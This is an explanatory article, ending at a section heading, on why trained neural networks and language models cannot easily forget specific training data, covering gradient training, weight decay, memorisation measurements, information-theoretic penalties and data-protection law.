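# Why trained AI models cannot forget on request, and what would let them

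## What a trained model stores and what a deletion request asks of it

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer affect it. The request may come from a person who wants her details erased, or from a developer who finds that someone slipped false examples into the data. Nobody has an inexpensive way to meet such a request fully for the large neural networks now in use. The dependable method is to retrain the model without the data.

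In 2015, Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, first posed the problem under the name "machine unlearning" in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Others had already worked out how to update a few specific learning algorithms incrementally. Cao and Yang wanted a general method that would leave a system running "as if the data had never existed", and proposed judging any such method by how completely and how quickly it makes the system forget.

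When a neural network is trained further on new material, it gets worse at some of what it learned before, because later training changes the same weights. This is called overwriting, or catastrophic forgetting. The people running the training do not choose what the network loses, and it keeps much that they might want removed. The question is why ordinary training gives nobody this control, and what would have to change, in the training or in the network's design, before a chosen piece of information could be removed on request.

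### Weights, loss and one step of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A large model has billions of weights, and once training ends they hold everything it has learned, so the model would work exactly as before if the developer destroyed every copy of the training text.

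To set the weights, the developer runs the model on a text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that really came next, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the predictions were bad. The usual loss for language models is the cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens and weights w it is

L(w) = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it. Suppose the text is "The capital of Peru is Lima" and the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.25. That token then contributes −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 1 it would have contributed nothing. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat, and researchers quote the loss in nats per token.

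Next comes the gradient, written ∇L(w). It is a list with one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Taken as a whole, the list is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Training steps the opposite way:

w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

The learning rate η is a small number that the developer sets. After one step on the sentence about Peru, the probability of "Lima" might be 0.26 and its contribution to the loss 1.35. The step on the next text starts from these updated weights. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of many texts, and most use a refined version of the rule. The finished model is still the result of a very long series of small changes, each spread over a large share of the same weights.

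### Deleting a row and removing a document's effect

A database keeps a customer's record in a row with a key. To delete the record, the software looks up the key and erases the row, leaving the other rows unchanged. Organisations still get this wrong. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, listed deleting data from back-ups as a recurring difficulty in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). But a back-up is a copy that can be deleted once someone finds it.

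Deletion is harder when a system has computed something from the row. Cao and Yang describe a lab member who lent his laptop to a friend, who used it to search for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The owner deleted the search from his history, but his phone kept showing him news about the programme because Google's software was still using what it had inferred from the search.

Some models can easily forget a training example. A spam filter might rely on counts, such as how many spam messages contain the word "prize". Removing a message from the filter then means subtracting one from each count to which it contributed. Cao and Yang proposed a more general version of this method. They rewrite the learning algorithm so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums, save those sums, and subtract the unwanted example's contribution from each. They tried it on their own version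 of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Retraining the detector to forget one polluted sample took over a day, while subtraction took less than a second.

A deep network cannot be reduced to a few saved sums. The gradient over a whole training set is a sum with one term for each document, but every term depends on the weights when it is computed. Leaving a document out of an early step slightly changes the weights after that step, which changes every later gradient, including the terms for all the other documents. Even a developer who had logged each of the document's own contributions could not undo its effect by subtracting them, because the changes to the other documents' terms would remain. The finished weights also contain no key for looking up a document. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Axios' *Machine forgetting* (January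 2024) that a model "isn't a repository where all the facts are cataloged."

### The model to compare with

The examples that someone wants removed are the forget set, and the remaining training examples are the retained set. The usual way to judge whether a deletion has worked is to compare the result with the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retained set alone. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on the same test inputs, and require it to stay within a small tolerance.

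Training involves chance, since the starting weights are random and the order of the examples usually is too. Two retraining runs on identical data therefore produce different models, so it would make no sense to require unlearning to reproduce the exact weights of either one. Exact unlearning means that the result has the same probability distribution as the retrained model, so unlearning is as likely as retraining to produce any given model. Full retraining meets this definition trivially, but its cost makes it "basically a 'non-starter'" for large models, Seth Neel of Harvard Business School told Axios.

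Approximate unlearning aims to produce a model close to the retrained one. The developer usually starts from the existing weights, adjusts them by further training, and then tests how close the result is. Certified unlearning is also approximate, but it comes with a proof of how large the remaining difference can be. The proof uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any property of the finished model, the chance of getting it from unlearning is at most e^ε times the chance of getting it from retraining, plus δ, and the same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact. Yu and colleagues point out that certified methods typically need access to the retained data or impose conditions on the original training, whereas most methods used on large language models compute gradients on the forget set and little else.

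The standard also fails to account for the order of training, which affects a model's behaviour. Developers train language models in stages, such as general text first, then instructions and safety training, and the same stages in a different order produce a different model. Yu and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that two such versions keep diverging when a developer applies the same unlearning steps to both, if those steps use only gradients on the forget set. At most one of them can then end up close to the retrained model. Their experiments on language models showed the same divergence. "The model that would have resulted without this data" therefore refers to a definite model only if someone also specifies how the rest of the training would have gone.

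### Four things people call forgetting

Suppose the forget set is a single forum post containing a woman's home address, and after some treatment the model no longer prints the address. Several different things may have happened.

The model may now decline to answer because the developer has filtered its outputs or trained it to refuse questions about where private people live. Its weights may still give the address a high probability after the right opening words, in which case anyone who gets around the filter or refusal can get the address.

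Instead, the model may no longer be able to answer, meaning that nobody has found a question that brings the address out. How reliable this is depends on who asked and how hard they tried. Microsoft researchers reported making Meta's language model Llama 2 forget the world of Harry Potter. According to Axios, other researchers then reworded the questions and found that some of the information remained.

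A model no longer holds the information only if nobody could recover the address from its weights by any method, even with a copy of the weights to inspect or train further. Asking the model questions cannot establish this, no matter how many fail to produce the address.

Matching a model that never saw the post is a separate goal from the other three, not simply a stricter version of them. If the address also appears in a public register in the retained set, a model retrained without the post may readily give it out, and a perfectly unlearned model should too. Conversely, a clumsy treatment might remove every trace of the address but leave the model producing nonsense whenever the woman's name comes up. That model would not match the retrained one, and an attentive user could infer from the nonsense that something had been removed. Exact and certified unlearning are both defined by comparison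 with the retrained model, so neither guarantees that the model won't output the address.

### Who asks for deletion, and why

Privacy was the first motive Cao and Yang gave, and one of their examples was a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker who had the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Perfectly deleting a patient's record would satisfy a request to remove it, but an attacker could presumably still guess her genes with some of that accuracy, because a model trained on other patients learns much the same relation between genes and doses.

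In the EU, people can demand erasure of their personal data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The right applies only on one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and has five exceptions, including freedom of expression. Whether it extends to a model's weights depends on whether they contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft issued for public consultation in July 2026, add that with current techniques "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". Where sensitive data such as health information appear in a model's output, the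 draft calls for immediate measures such as stronger output filters, with unlearning as a possible alternative if it ever becomes able to guarantee deletion. The GDPR itself may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Under this position, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, a company that finds such sensitive data would have to delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Both the EDPB draft and the member states' position leave room for a model that still contains sensitive data, as long as it does not disclose them.

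Copyright holders may want less than that or much more. Neel suggested to Axios that in some copyright disputes it might be enough to stop a model from reproducing a work word for word, even if an expert could still tell that the work was in the training data. That would not satisfy an author who never gave permission and wants the model to get no benefit from her book, because she is asking for a model retrained without it.

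Developers also have reasons to delete training data. An attacker who can plant examples in a malware detector's training data can cause it to miss certain malware, and Cao and Yang cite an attack in which mislabelling 3% of the examples made detection significantly worse. Retraining without the planted examples gives the developer the model she wants, but only if she finds all of them, because any she misses stay in the retained set. Plain errors call for the same remedy, as do entries attributed to the wrong person, such as the search on the borrowed laptop.

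The standard fits dangerous knowledge least well. Someone who wants a model to be useless for making a biological weapon does not care which documents the knowledge came from, and may not be able to list them. The knowledge may be scattered across thousands of ordinary scientific papers that everyone wants to keep, so a model retrained without the worst documents could still piece much of it together. This person needs the model to lack the information, or at least to be unable to produce it for anyone, however determined. In Axios, Lipton advised policymakers to assume, for such high-stakes uses, that mature unlearning technology did not yet exist.

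## How training writes information into the weights, and why nothing in the objective takes it out

Gradient steps put everything a trained model holds into its weights. In a model with only two weights, we can work out these steps by hand, including what happens to one item when the model then trains on others.

### One item in two weights

The model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so for an input x = (x₁, x₂) it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0. If the right answer is y, the loss is half the squared error:

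ℓ(w) = ½ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y)²

The gradient of this loss is the error (the prediction minus y) times the input. The learning rate is 0.5.

Item A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. At first the model predicts 0, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). Subtracting half the gradient from the weights gives (0.5, 0). The error is now −0.5, so the second step adds 0.25 to the first weight and the third adds 0.125, which brings it to 0.875.

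The steps shrink because the gradient is proportional to the remaining error. After enough steps, A produces practically no gradient and the weights stay where they are. If the developer then deletes A from the training data and continues training, this removes the slight remaining pull towards 1 but adds no pull back towards 0. The objective, the quantity that training tries to lower, is a sum over the items still in the data, so retaining information about a deleted item does not in itself raise it.

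The only other item is B, with input (0, 1) and target 1. Because B's first input is zero, its gradient for the first weight is also zero, and that weight stays at 0.875 however long training on B continues. A model retrained from scratch on B alone would still have a first weight of 0, so further training on the retained set never produces the retrained model.

Now go back to the weights (0.875, 0) and train on item C instead, with the input (0.6, 0.8) and the target 0. The model predicts 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, which is 0.525 too high. The gradient is (0.315, 0.42), and the step gives the weights (0.7175, −0.21). The prediction for A has dropped from 0.875 to 0.7175, although C has nothing to do with A except that both use the first weight. In general, a step on one item changes the prediction for another by

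−η × (error on the first item) × (dot product of the two inputs)

which here is −0.5 × 0.525 × 0.6 = −0.1575. B did no damage because its dot product with A is zero.

Training on C only partly overwrites what the model learned from A. Each further step on C halves C's error, so C's gradient shrinks just as A's did, and the weights settle at (0.56, −0.42). The model then gets C exactly right but still predicts 0.56 for A. A model retrained on C alone would predict 0 for A, because the starting weights already give the right answer for C and never move. If A stays in the data, the model relearns it. One step on A after the first step on C raises the prediction for A back to 0.859, and alternating between the two leads to the weights (1, −0.75), which fit both.

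### Weight decay

Many developers also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. It can remove information without any new data. With a decay of 1% per step and A gone from the data, the first weight would fall from 0.875 to about 0.32 in 100 steps. But the second weight and all the others decay at the same rate, whichever item set their values, so the only information that lasts is what training on the remaining data keeps restoring.

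Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, worked out this balance for the case where each item has its own weight. If an item turns up in a fraction p of the steps, and d is the decay per step, its weight settles on average at this fraction of its target:

(1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp)

With η = 0.5 and d = 0.01, an item that appears in one step out of ten keeps 83% of its full strength, while one that appears in one step out of a thousand keeps 5%. Uniform decay therefore favors frequent items. Gao and Zhang and Sun point out that the rule does not depend on meaning, so a common mistake survives while a rare but important fact may be lost.

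Another experiment used a small network in which all items shared weights. It had to learn 512 arbitrary pairings of an identifier with one of eight labels. At a decay of 1.2% per step, the network retained only 1.3% of a chosen group of rare pairings, but it retained 82% when the group appeared about 3.4 times as often. Without decay, the extra exposure made almost no difference. The order of training also affected retention. With exactly the same samples and decay, the average probability the network gave the correct label for the chosen pairings was 0.42 when their extra repetitions came early and 0.72 when they came late. For the other pairings, it fell from 0.51 to 0.14. These tasks are synthetic, and the simple formula did not predict the shared network's behavior well, because the exposure needed for survival rose much faster with decay than the formula predicted.

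In the two-weight model, weight decay would let a developer delete A by training on the retained set for long enough. With decay, any dataset has a single best setting of the weights, and training reaches it from any starting point. This is not guaranteed in deep networks, because the weights that training reaches depend on where it started.

### The same accounting in a language model

Large language models usually train with AdamW, a refined version of the gradient step. AdamW follows a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, and it applies weight decay. In Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, there is an exact account of what one such step does to the loss on any chosen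 sequence x:

ℓ(w_new; x) − ℓ(w_old; x) = Σ I_z(x) + I_momentum(x) + I_decay(x)

The sum has one term for each example z in the batch. Every term on the right, whether it comes from an example, momentum or decay, has the same form:

I(x) = −‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ(x), u)

Here u is the part of the update that comes from that source, and AdamW subtracts it from the weights. Φ(x) is the gradient of x's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new. Its length ‖Φ(x)‖ is the sensitivity, or how strongly x's loss reacts to changes in the weights, and ‖u‖ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment. It is 1 when the update lowers x's loss as directly as possible, 0 when the update has no effect on x's loss, and −1 when the update raises it as directly as possible.

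In the step on C, for example, the gradient of A's loss went from (−0.125, 0) to (−0.2825, 0), so the average gradient has length 0.20375. The update had size 0.2625, and its alignment with A was −0.6. The product, −0.20375 × 0.2625 × (−0.6), is 0.0321, which is exactly how much A's loss rose. Using only the gradient from before the step would have given 0.0197. For a step on B, the alignment is zero, so A's loss does not change.

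None of these terms depends on whether anyone wants the model to keep x. The loss on x rises only as a side effect of updates made for other reasons.

Eichin and colleagues applied the decomposition to Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They compared 32 memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data with 32 that occurred at most five times, and with two control groups that the model had not memorised. The groups hardly differed in the size of their updates, but they differed in alignment. In the version of Pythia with a billion weights, the much-repeated memorised sequences had an alignment of about 0.3 to 0.4 with the updates from their own occurrences. The figure was about 0.25 for the rare memorised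 sequences and 0.18 for the controls. (In the two-weight model an item's alignment with its own update is always 1. AdamW lowers it by rescaling every weight's step separately, and the rest of the batch also moves the weights.)

From about step 256 until the end of training, updates from other data increasingly worked against the much-repeated memorised sequences. These updates kept overwriting the sequences, and each new occurrence repaired the damage, as a further step on A did after C. For the rare memorised sequences, the alignment with updates from other data stayed near zero. These sequences seem to lie in directions that other training hardly changes, like A's weight during the training on B, so a few occurrences were enough for the model to retain them. If so, ordinary training is unlikely to remove a text that appeared only once or twice.

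Such sequences are exceptions, though. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models seldom memorise text with few duplicates. In one study it cites, models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on the data with duplicates removed.

The decomposition is exact, but the Pythia measurements are approximate. Pythia's developers did not release the running averages that AdamW keeps, so Eichin and colleagues left out the momentum term, estimated the gradient sizes from 256 other sequences, and simulated one update at each saved version of the model. The groups are small, and the results cover only word-for-word memorisation in models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Other data and weight decay damaged memorised text less in the larger models, and in the largest, weight decay helped it slightly.

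Weight decay in Pythia was weak. At each step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient, which was 0.01 for Pythia. If the learning rate stayed at 0.0003, a weight changed only by decay would keep 74% of its value after 100,000 steps. The coefficient was 4 in the experiment by Gao and colleagues with 1.2% decay per step.

Eichin and colleagues also used their scores to look for the weights most responsible for memorisation. They added up the scores across all 64 memorised sequences and set roughly 0.002% of the weights to zero, chosen from those outside the model's input and output tables of tokens. The billion-weight model then recited none of the sequences, and its loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1. Zeroing a single attention head in the first layer, one of the components that carry information between positions in the text, had almost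 the same effect but raised the loss on the controls somewhat more. A component that so many unrelated texts depend on is more likely to be part of a general mechanism for reciting than the place where any one of them is stored, so zeroing it probably doesn't delete the texts. The same search for a single head failed in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

### Prediction as compression

A language model's loss on a text also measures how small a file the text can be compressed into using the model's predictions. With arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, a token with probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. When the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.25, storing the word took 2 bits. After one training step raised the probability to 0.26, it took 1.94 bits. Every step that lowers the loss on a text shortens the compressed text by the same amount, once the loss is converted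 from nats to bits.

Reading the compressed file also requires the weights. A fair comparison of file sizes would therefore count them, but the usual training loss does not. As a result, moving a detail from the text into the weights lowers the loss with no offsetting penalty, even if the detail is of no use for any other text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this link to measure how much training data a model holds. Memorisation is the part of a model's performance on an example that it would lose without that example in its training data. A model that has seen the value of 2¹⁰⁰ written out may give the right answer from memory or because it can multiply. To separate the two, they compare the model with a reference model representing general knowledge of the data, and count only the extra bits the trained model saves on the example.

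Random data make the comparison simple because they have no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a model can encode a sequence in fewer bits, it must have memorised some of it. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture, from about 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps on data sets of different sizes. The models memorised small data sets completely. On larger ones, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per weight, which is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights could hold about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 of the random sequences.

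Each weight took 16 bits of memory in these runs. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added precision was not used to store data. All these figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the result alongside an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained by training models on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the procedure of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight for its own family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. It again found a lower bound, of 2.00 bits per weight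 on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On the largest data sets, some of its runs registered no memorisation because no single sequence had dropped below 704 bits, even though the adapters had learned the general statistics of the random tokens. A model's measured capacity therefore depends on what it has to store, how long it trains and how the experimenter counts. A few bits per weight is a fair summary, but these measurements don't support a more precise figure.

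Even at the highest of these estimates, a model has far too little capacity to keep all its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. They found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full. With more data, this memorisation falls and the models begin to do better on new text, perhaps because they can save space only by sharing information between passages. For models trained on more than about 100 tokens per weight, they predict that an attacker who looks only at the loss cannot tell whether an average passage was in the training data. Most passages would then leave very little to delete. The prediction is about average passages, though, not exceptions such as the sequences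 that Pythia recites.

A model's capacity limits how much it can store in total. While there is room, storing another detail carries no penalty. Once there is none, training tends to keep the details that lower the loss most. In both cases, removing a detail's source from the data creates no pressure to remove the detail from the weights, unless the space is needed for something else.

### What a charge for stored information would look like

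The obvious remedy is to count the weights in the size of the file. This is the principle of minimum description length: choose the model for which the description of the weights and the data compressed with their help are shortest together. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied it to neural networks in 1993. In Achille and Soatto (2017), *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, the objective takes this form:

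(total loss on the data) + β · I(w; D)

I(w; D) is the mutual information between the weights w and the data set D, which measures how much knowing the finished weights reduces uncertainty about the data. It is zero if the weights are constant or pure noise, and largest if they amount to a copy of the data set. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of information.

Nobody can calculate I(w; D) from a single finished model, because it depends on all the data sets the developer might have used and all the weights training might have produced. But a developer can limit it by adding random noise to the weights during training. If the first weight in the small model had to work despite random shifts of about 0.1, the difference between 0.875 and 0.86 could carry almost no information. The network would have to use coarser values, with greater precision only where it reduced the loss enough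 to be worthwhile.

Achille and Soatto tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. Without the penalty, a network learns even these labels with high accuracy, but only by memorising them. With it, the network abruptly stopped fitting the random labels once β passed a threshold, as their theory had predicted. Guessing among ten equally likely labels gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per picture. Memorising the label removes that loss but adds at least 2.3 nats of information to the weights, which the penalty multiplies by β, so memorising lowers the total of loss and penalty only when β is below 1. With the real labels, the information needed did not keep growing with the number of pictures, because the network could use features shared by pictures of the same class.

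The same arithmetic applies to the woman's home address. If the weights could store it with perfect efficiency, an address that appeared once would not be worth keeping at any β above 1, and one that appeared on twenty pages would be worth keeping until β reached 20. So the penalty, like weight decay, keeps or removes information according to how often it is useful. It would remove many addresses that nobody had asked to remove, along with rare facts that people want, which would lower accuracy, and it would still keep a much-copied address whose owner had asked for its removal.

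A penalty on the full description of the weights, whatever data they came from, would change what happens after a deletion. Once the developer takes the address out of the data, keeping it in the weights still adds to the penalty but no longer lowers the loss on anything, so further training would tend to remove it. Under the standard objective, removing it brings no improvement. In their 2020 work on selective forgetting, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto targeted the forget set more directly. They treated deletion as limiting the information that the weights still hold about that set, and added noise to the finished weights to destroy that information.

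Weight decay is a crude penalty on the description length of the weights. Gao and colleagues show that, when the steps are small, training with decay approximately minimises the loss plus (d/2η)·‖w‖², a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Size can stand in for description length under certain assumptions about how the weights would be encoded, but only loosely. The penalty is larger for a weight of exactly 1 than for a weight of 0.123456, although the second takes more digits to write down. It is also the same for two weights of equal size, even if one helps encode a rule that millions of texts rely on and the other a single address.

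### Whether gradient descent compresses by itself

Training might still discard information even if nothing in the loss penalizes keeping it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that it does. They trained small networks on a task with 12 binary inputs and one yes-or-no answer. For each layer, they tracked how much information its activations, the numbers it computes from an input, carried about that input and about the answer. Both quantities rose at first, but for most of the training the information about the input fell while the networks kept predicting well. They attributed this compression to the randomness of gradient steps on small batches, and believed it was largely why deep networks do well on new data. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the finding was surprising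 because the loss contains no term for compression.

According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps what helps predict the answer and discards everything else about the input.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, then changed only the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. With ReLU, a more common function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression disappeared from the hidden layers.

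Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the method of measurement. In a network without noise, the information that a continuous activation carries about the input is generally infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted the activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. As the weights of a tanh network grow, more activations fall into the outermost bins, and the measured information drops. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so they don't collect in this way. Saxe and colleagues also trained networks on all the data at once, which removes the randomness from the gradient steps, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. Some networks did badly on new data despite compressing, and others did well without it. Part of the original idea held up, since networks did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but they lost it while learning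 the task and not in a separate phase afterwards.

The dispute then turned to measurement. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response to the critics said they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Saxe and colleagues had obtained similar results with two other estimators, and in purely linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a level of noise. Later experiments gave mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists several that found compression in ReLU networks, including one where it appeared only with weight decay, which suggests that an explicit penalty produced it. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review by Geiger that considered the absence of compression more likely, and a study by Lorenzen and colleagues that found compression consistently only in the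 output layer.

Research on large language models has since revived the idea. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed the openly released OLMo2 models through their training. In the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions, the activations first gained information and then slowly lost some of what they carried about the input, much as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described. The 1-billion-weight version completed the first phase but then drifted away from the theoretical optimum. The measurements cover only a few neighbouring tokens of context, and the optimum is a simplified one, looser than the true bound. Still, large models may well go through a separate compression phase, even if the original explanation for it was wrong.

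Compression would not amount to deletion, because all these experiments measure what a layer keeps about the text it is currently processing, while a deletion request concerns what the weights keep about the training data. A model that has memorised the woman's address could discard nearly everything about a prompt except that it is a request for her address, and then print the address. Its activations would be highly compressed, but its weights would still hold the address. The theory does not predict that training would remove such details either, since a layer is supposed to discard only what does not help with prediction, and a memorised address helps to predict the training text that contains it.

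Achille and Soatto prove, under assumptions about the network, that the information in the weights limits the information in the activations. They also argue that gradient descent tends to keep the information in the weights low even without an explicit penalty. But the ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 comparison was trained without such a penalty and still learned the random labels, so any such tendency was too weak to prevent memorization.

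## Why accurate prediction requires keeping details of rare examples

Networks usually become less accurate when developers stop them from memorising single examples, whether with a penalty on stored information or with noise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that part of this loss is unavoidable because, on many kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to memorise examples it has seen only once, including some that will never be useful.

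### Groups seen only once

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small groups. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, show many species, whether close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these combinations are common and a great many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. Members of a group share a label, but the learner may be unable to predict that label reliably until it has seen one of them.

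In a training set of n examples, some groups appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all data, the model will probably be given another example from it, so the label is worth remembering. If the group is far rarer, remembering its label has almost no value. A single example is not enough to tell these cases apart. An address from a forum post that nobody will ever mention again may look just like the address of a small museum that visitors will ask about.

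One of Feldman's examples has two kinds of group. With 1,000 training examples, there would be 500 common groups, each making up a thousandth of the data, and 500,000 outlier groups, each making up a millionth. About 184 common groups and 500 outlier groups will appear exactly once in the training set. Suppose there are two possible labels and the learner ignores all 684 single examples. It then has to guess on the 18.4% of future cases that come from those 184 common groups, which adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. The 500 outlier groups account for only 0.05% of future cases. A learner that knew the frequencies would memorise the 184 common-group labels and skip the rest, but one that doesn't know them has to memorise all 684 to be as accurate.

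Feldman defines memorisation as a difference between two probabilities. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a training set S,

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ]

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of an unusual bird in 95% of the training runs that include the photograph and in 10% of those that leave it out. Its memorisation of that label is the difference, 0.85. For an ordinary sparrow the two figures might be 99% and 98%, because the network can learn the label from the other sparrows in the data. Average memorisation over the training set almost exactly equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A network that gets 100% of its training labels right but only 80% of new ones therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.2.

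### The cost of each example left out

Feldman's main theorem gives a price for every single example that the model fails to fit, meaning that the trained model predicts the wrong label for it:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The chance that a group appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appear once, or the chance that the next case comes from one particular such group. In the example with 1,000 training examples, 27% of the examples that are the only one from their group come from common groups, and τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

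To model a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, the item ranked about 4,400th has a frequency of 1/n, and the rarest has 0.09/n. The formula gives a τ₁ of about 0.47/n, so each unfitted example adds roughly 0.001 percentage points to the error. About 17% of the samples, or 8,500, are the only sample of their item, and these items account for 8% of future cases. A learner that ignores these samples still guesses some of the labels correctly. With ten equally common labels, it gets one in ten right, which adds about 7 points to the lowest achievable error of 15%. With two labels, ignoring them adds 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

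The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If the label on a single example is more likely to be right than any other, the best policy is to fit it, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong. Not fitting it lowers expected accuracy in proportion to how much more likely it is than the next best label.

The theorem depends on how often each group appears in the data. If no groups have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring the single examples reduces accuracy by almost nothing. What the model learns from one member of a group must also apply to the others. Otherwise, fitting an example's label would help only with exact copies of that example. Feldman proves that learning carries over in this way for certain simple classifiers and expects the same of deep networks. He and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on standard image collections. Removing the memorised examples from the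 training data made the networks significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking pictures, one in the training data and one in the test set, where classifying the test picture correctly depended on training with the other.

### From labels to whole examples

A label is only a few bits, and people who ask for deletion usually worry about the rest of the example. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks in which an accurate learner has to keep most of the rest of the example too.

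In one task, every example is a string of bits, and the learner must say which group a new string belongs to. Each group fixes the bits at a few positions and fills the others at random. Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits and each group fixes 360 of them. A new member of a group will match an earlier member at about 5,180 positions, while a string from another group will match it at about 5,000. With only one earlier member, the learner cannot tell which 360 positions matter. If it stores only some of the positions, the difference is harder to detect, and it makes more mistakes when there are many groups to choose from. The learner therefore has to keep a large part of the string, even though more than 96% of the bits are random.

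The other task resembles language modelling. Each group has a hidden reference string, and a training example shows the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and possibly containing errors. At test time the model sees another such beginning and has to predict the next bit. Since that bit could be at any position, the model has to remember nearly everything it saw of the string.

For both tasks, Brown and colleagues proved that a learner close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

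I(X; M | P) ≥ c · n · d

where X is the training set of n examples with d bits each, M is the finished model, P is the true source of the data and c is a positive constant. The left side is the information that the model gives about the training set to someone who already knows everything about the source. The learner thus has to keep a constant fraction of its training data, even though most of what it keeps is irrelevant to the task. For some of these tasks, a learner that knew the source could write down an equally good model that is exponentially smaller.

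A bound on information does not prove that anyone can extract the data. Brown and colleagues tested whether they could, using synthetic strings of the first kind. They trained simple classifiers and neural networks, then searched for the inputs that each model assigned most confidently to a given group. On average, this recovered over 97% of the bits of the single examples.

### How more examples reduce the burden

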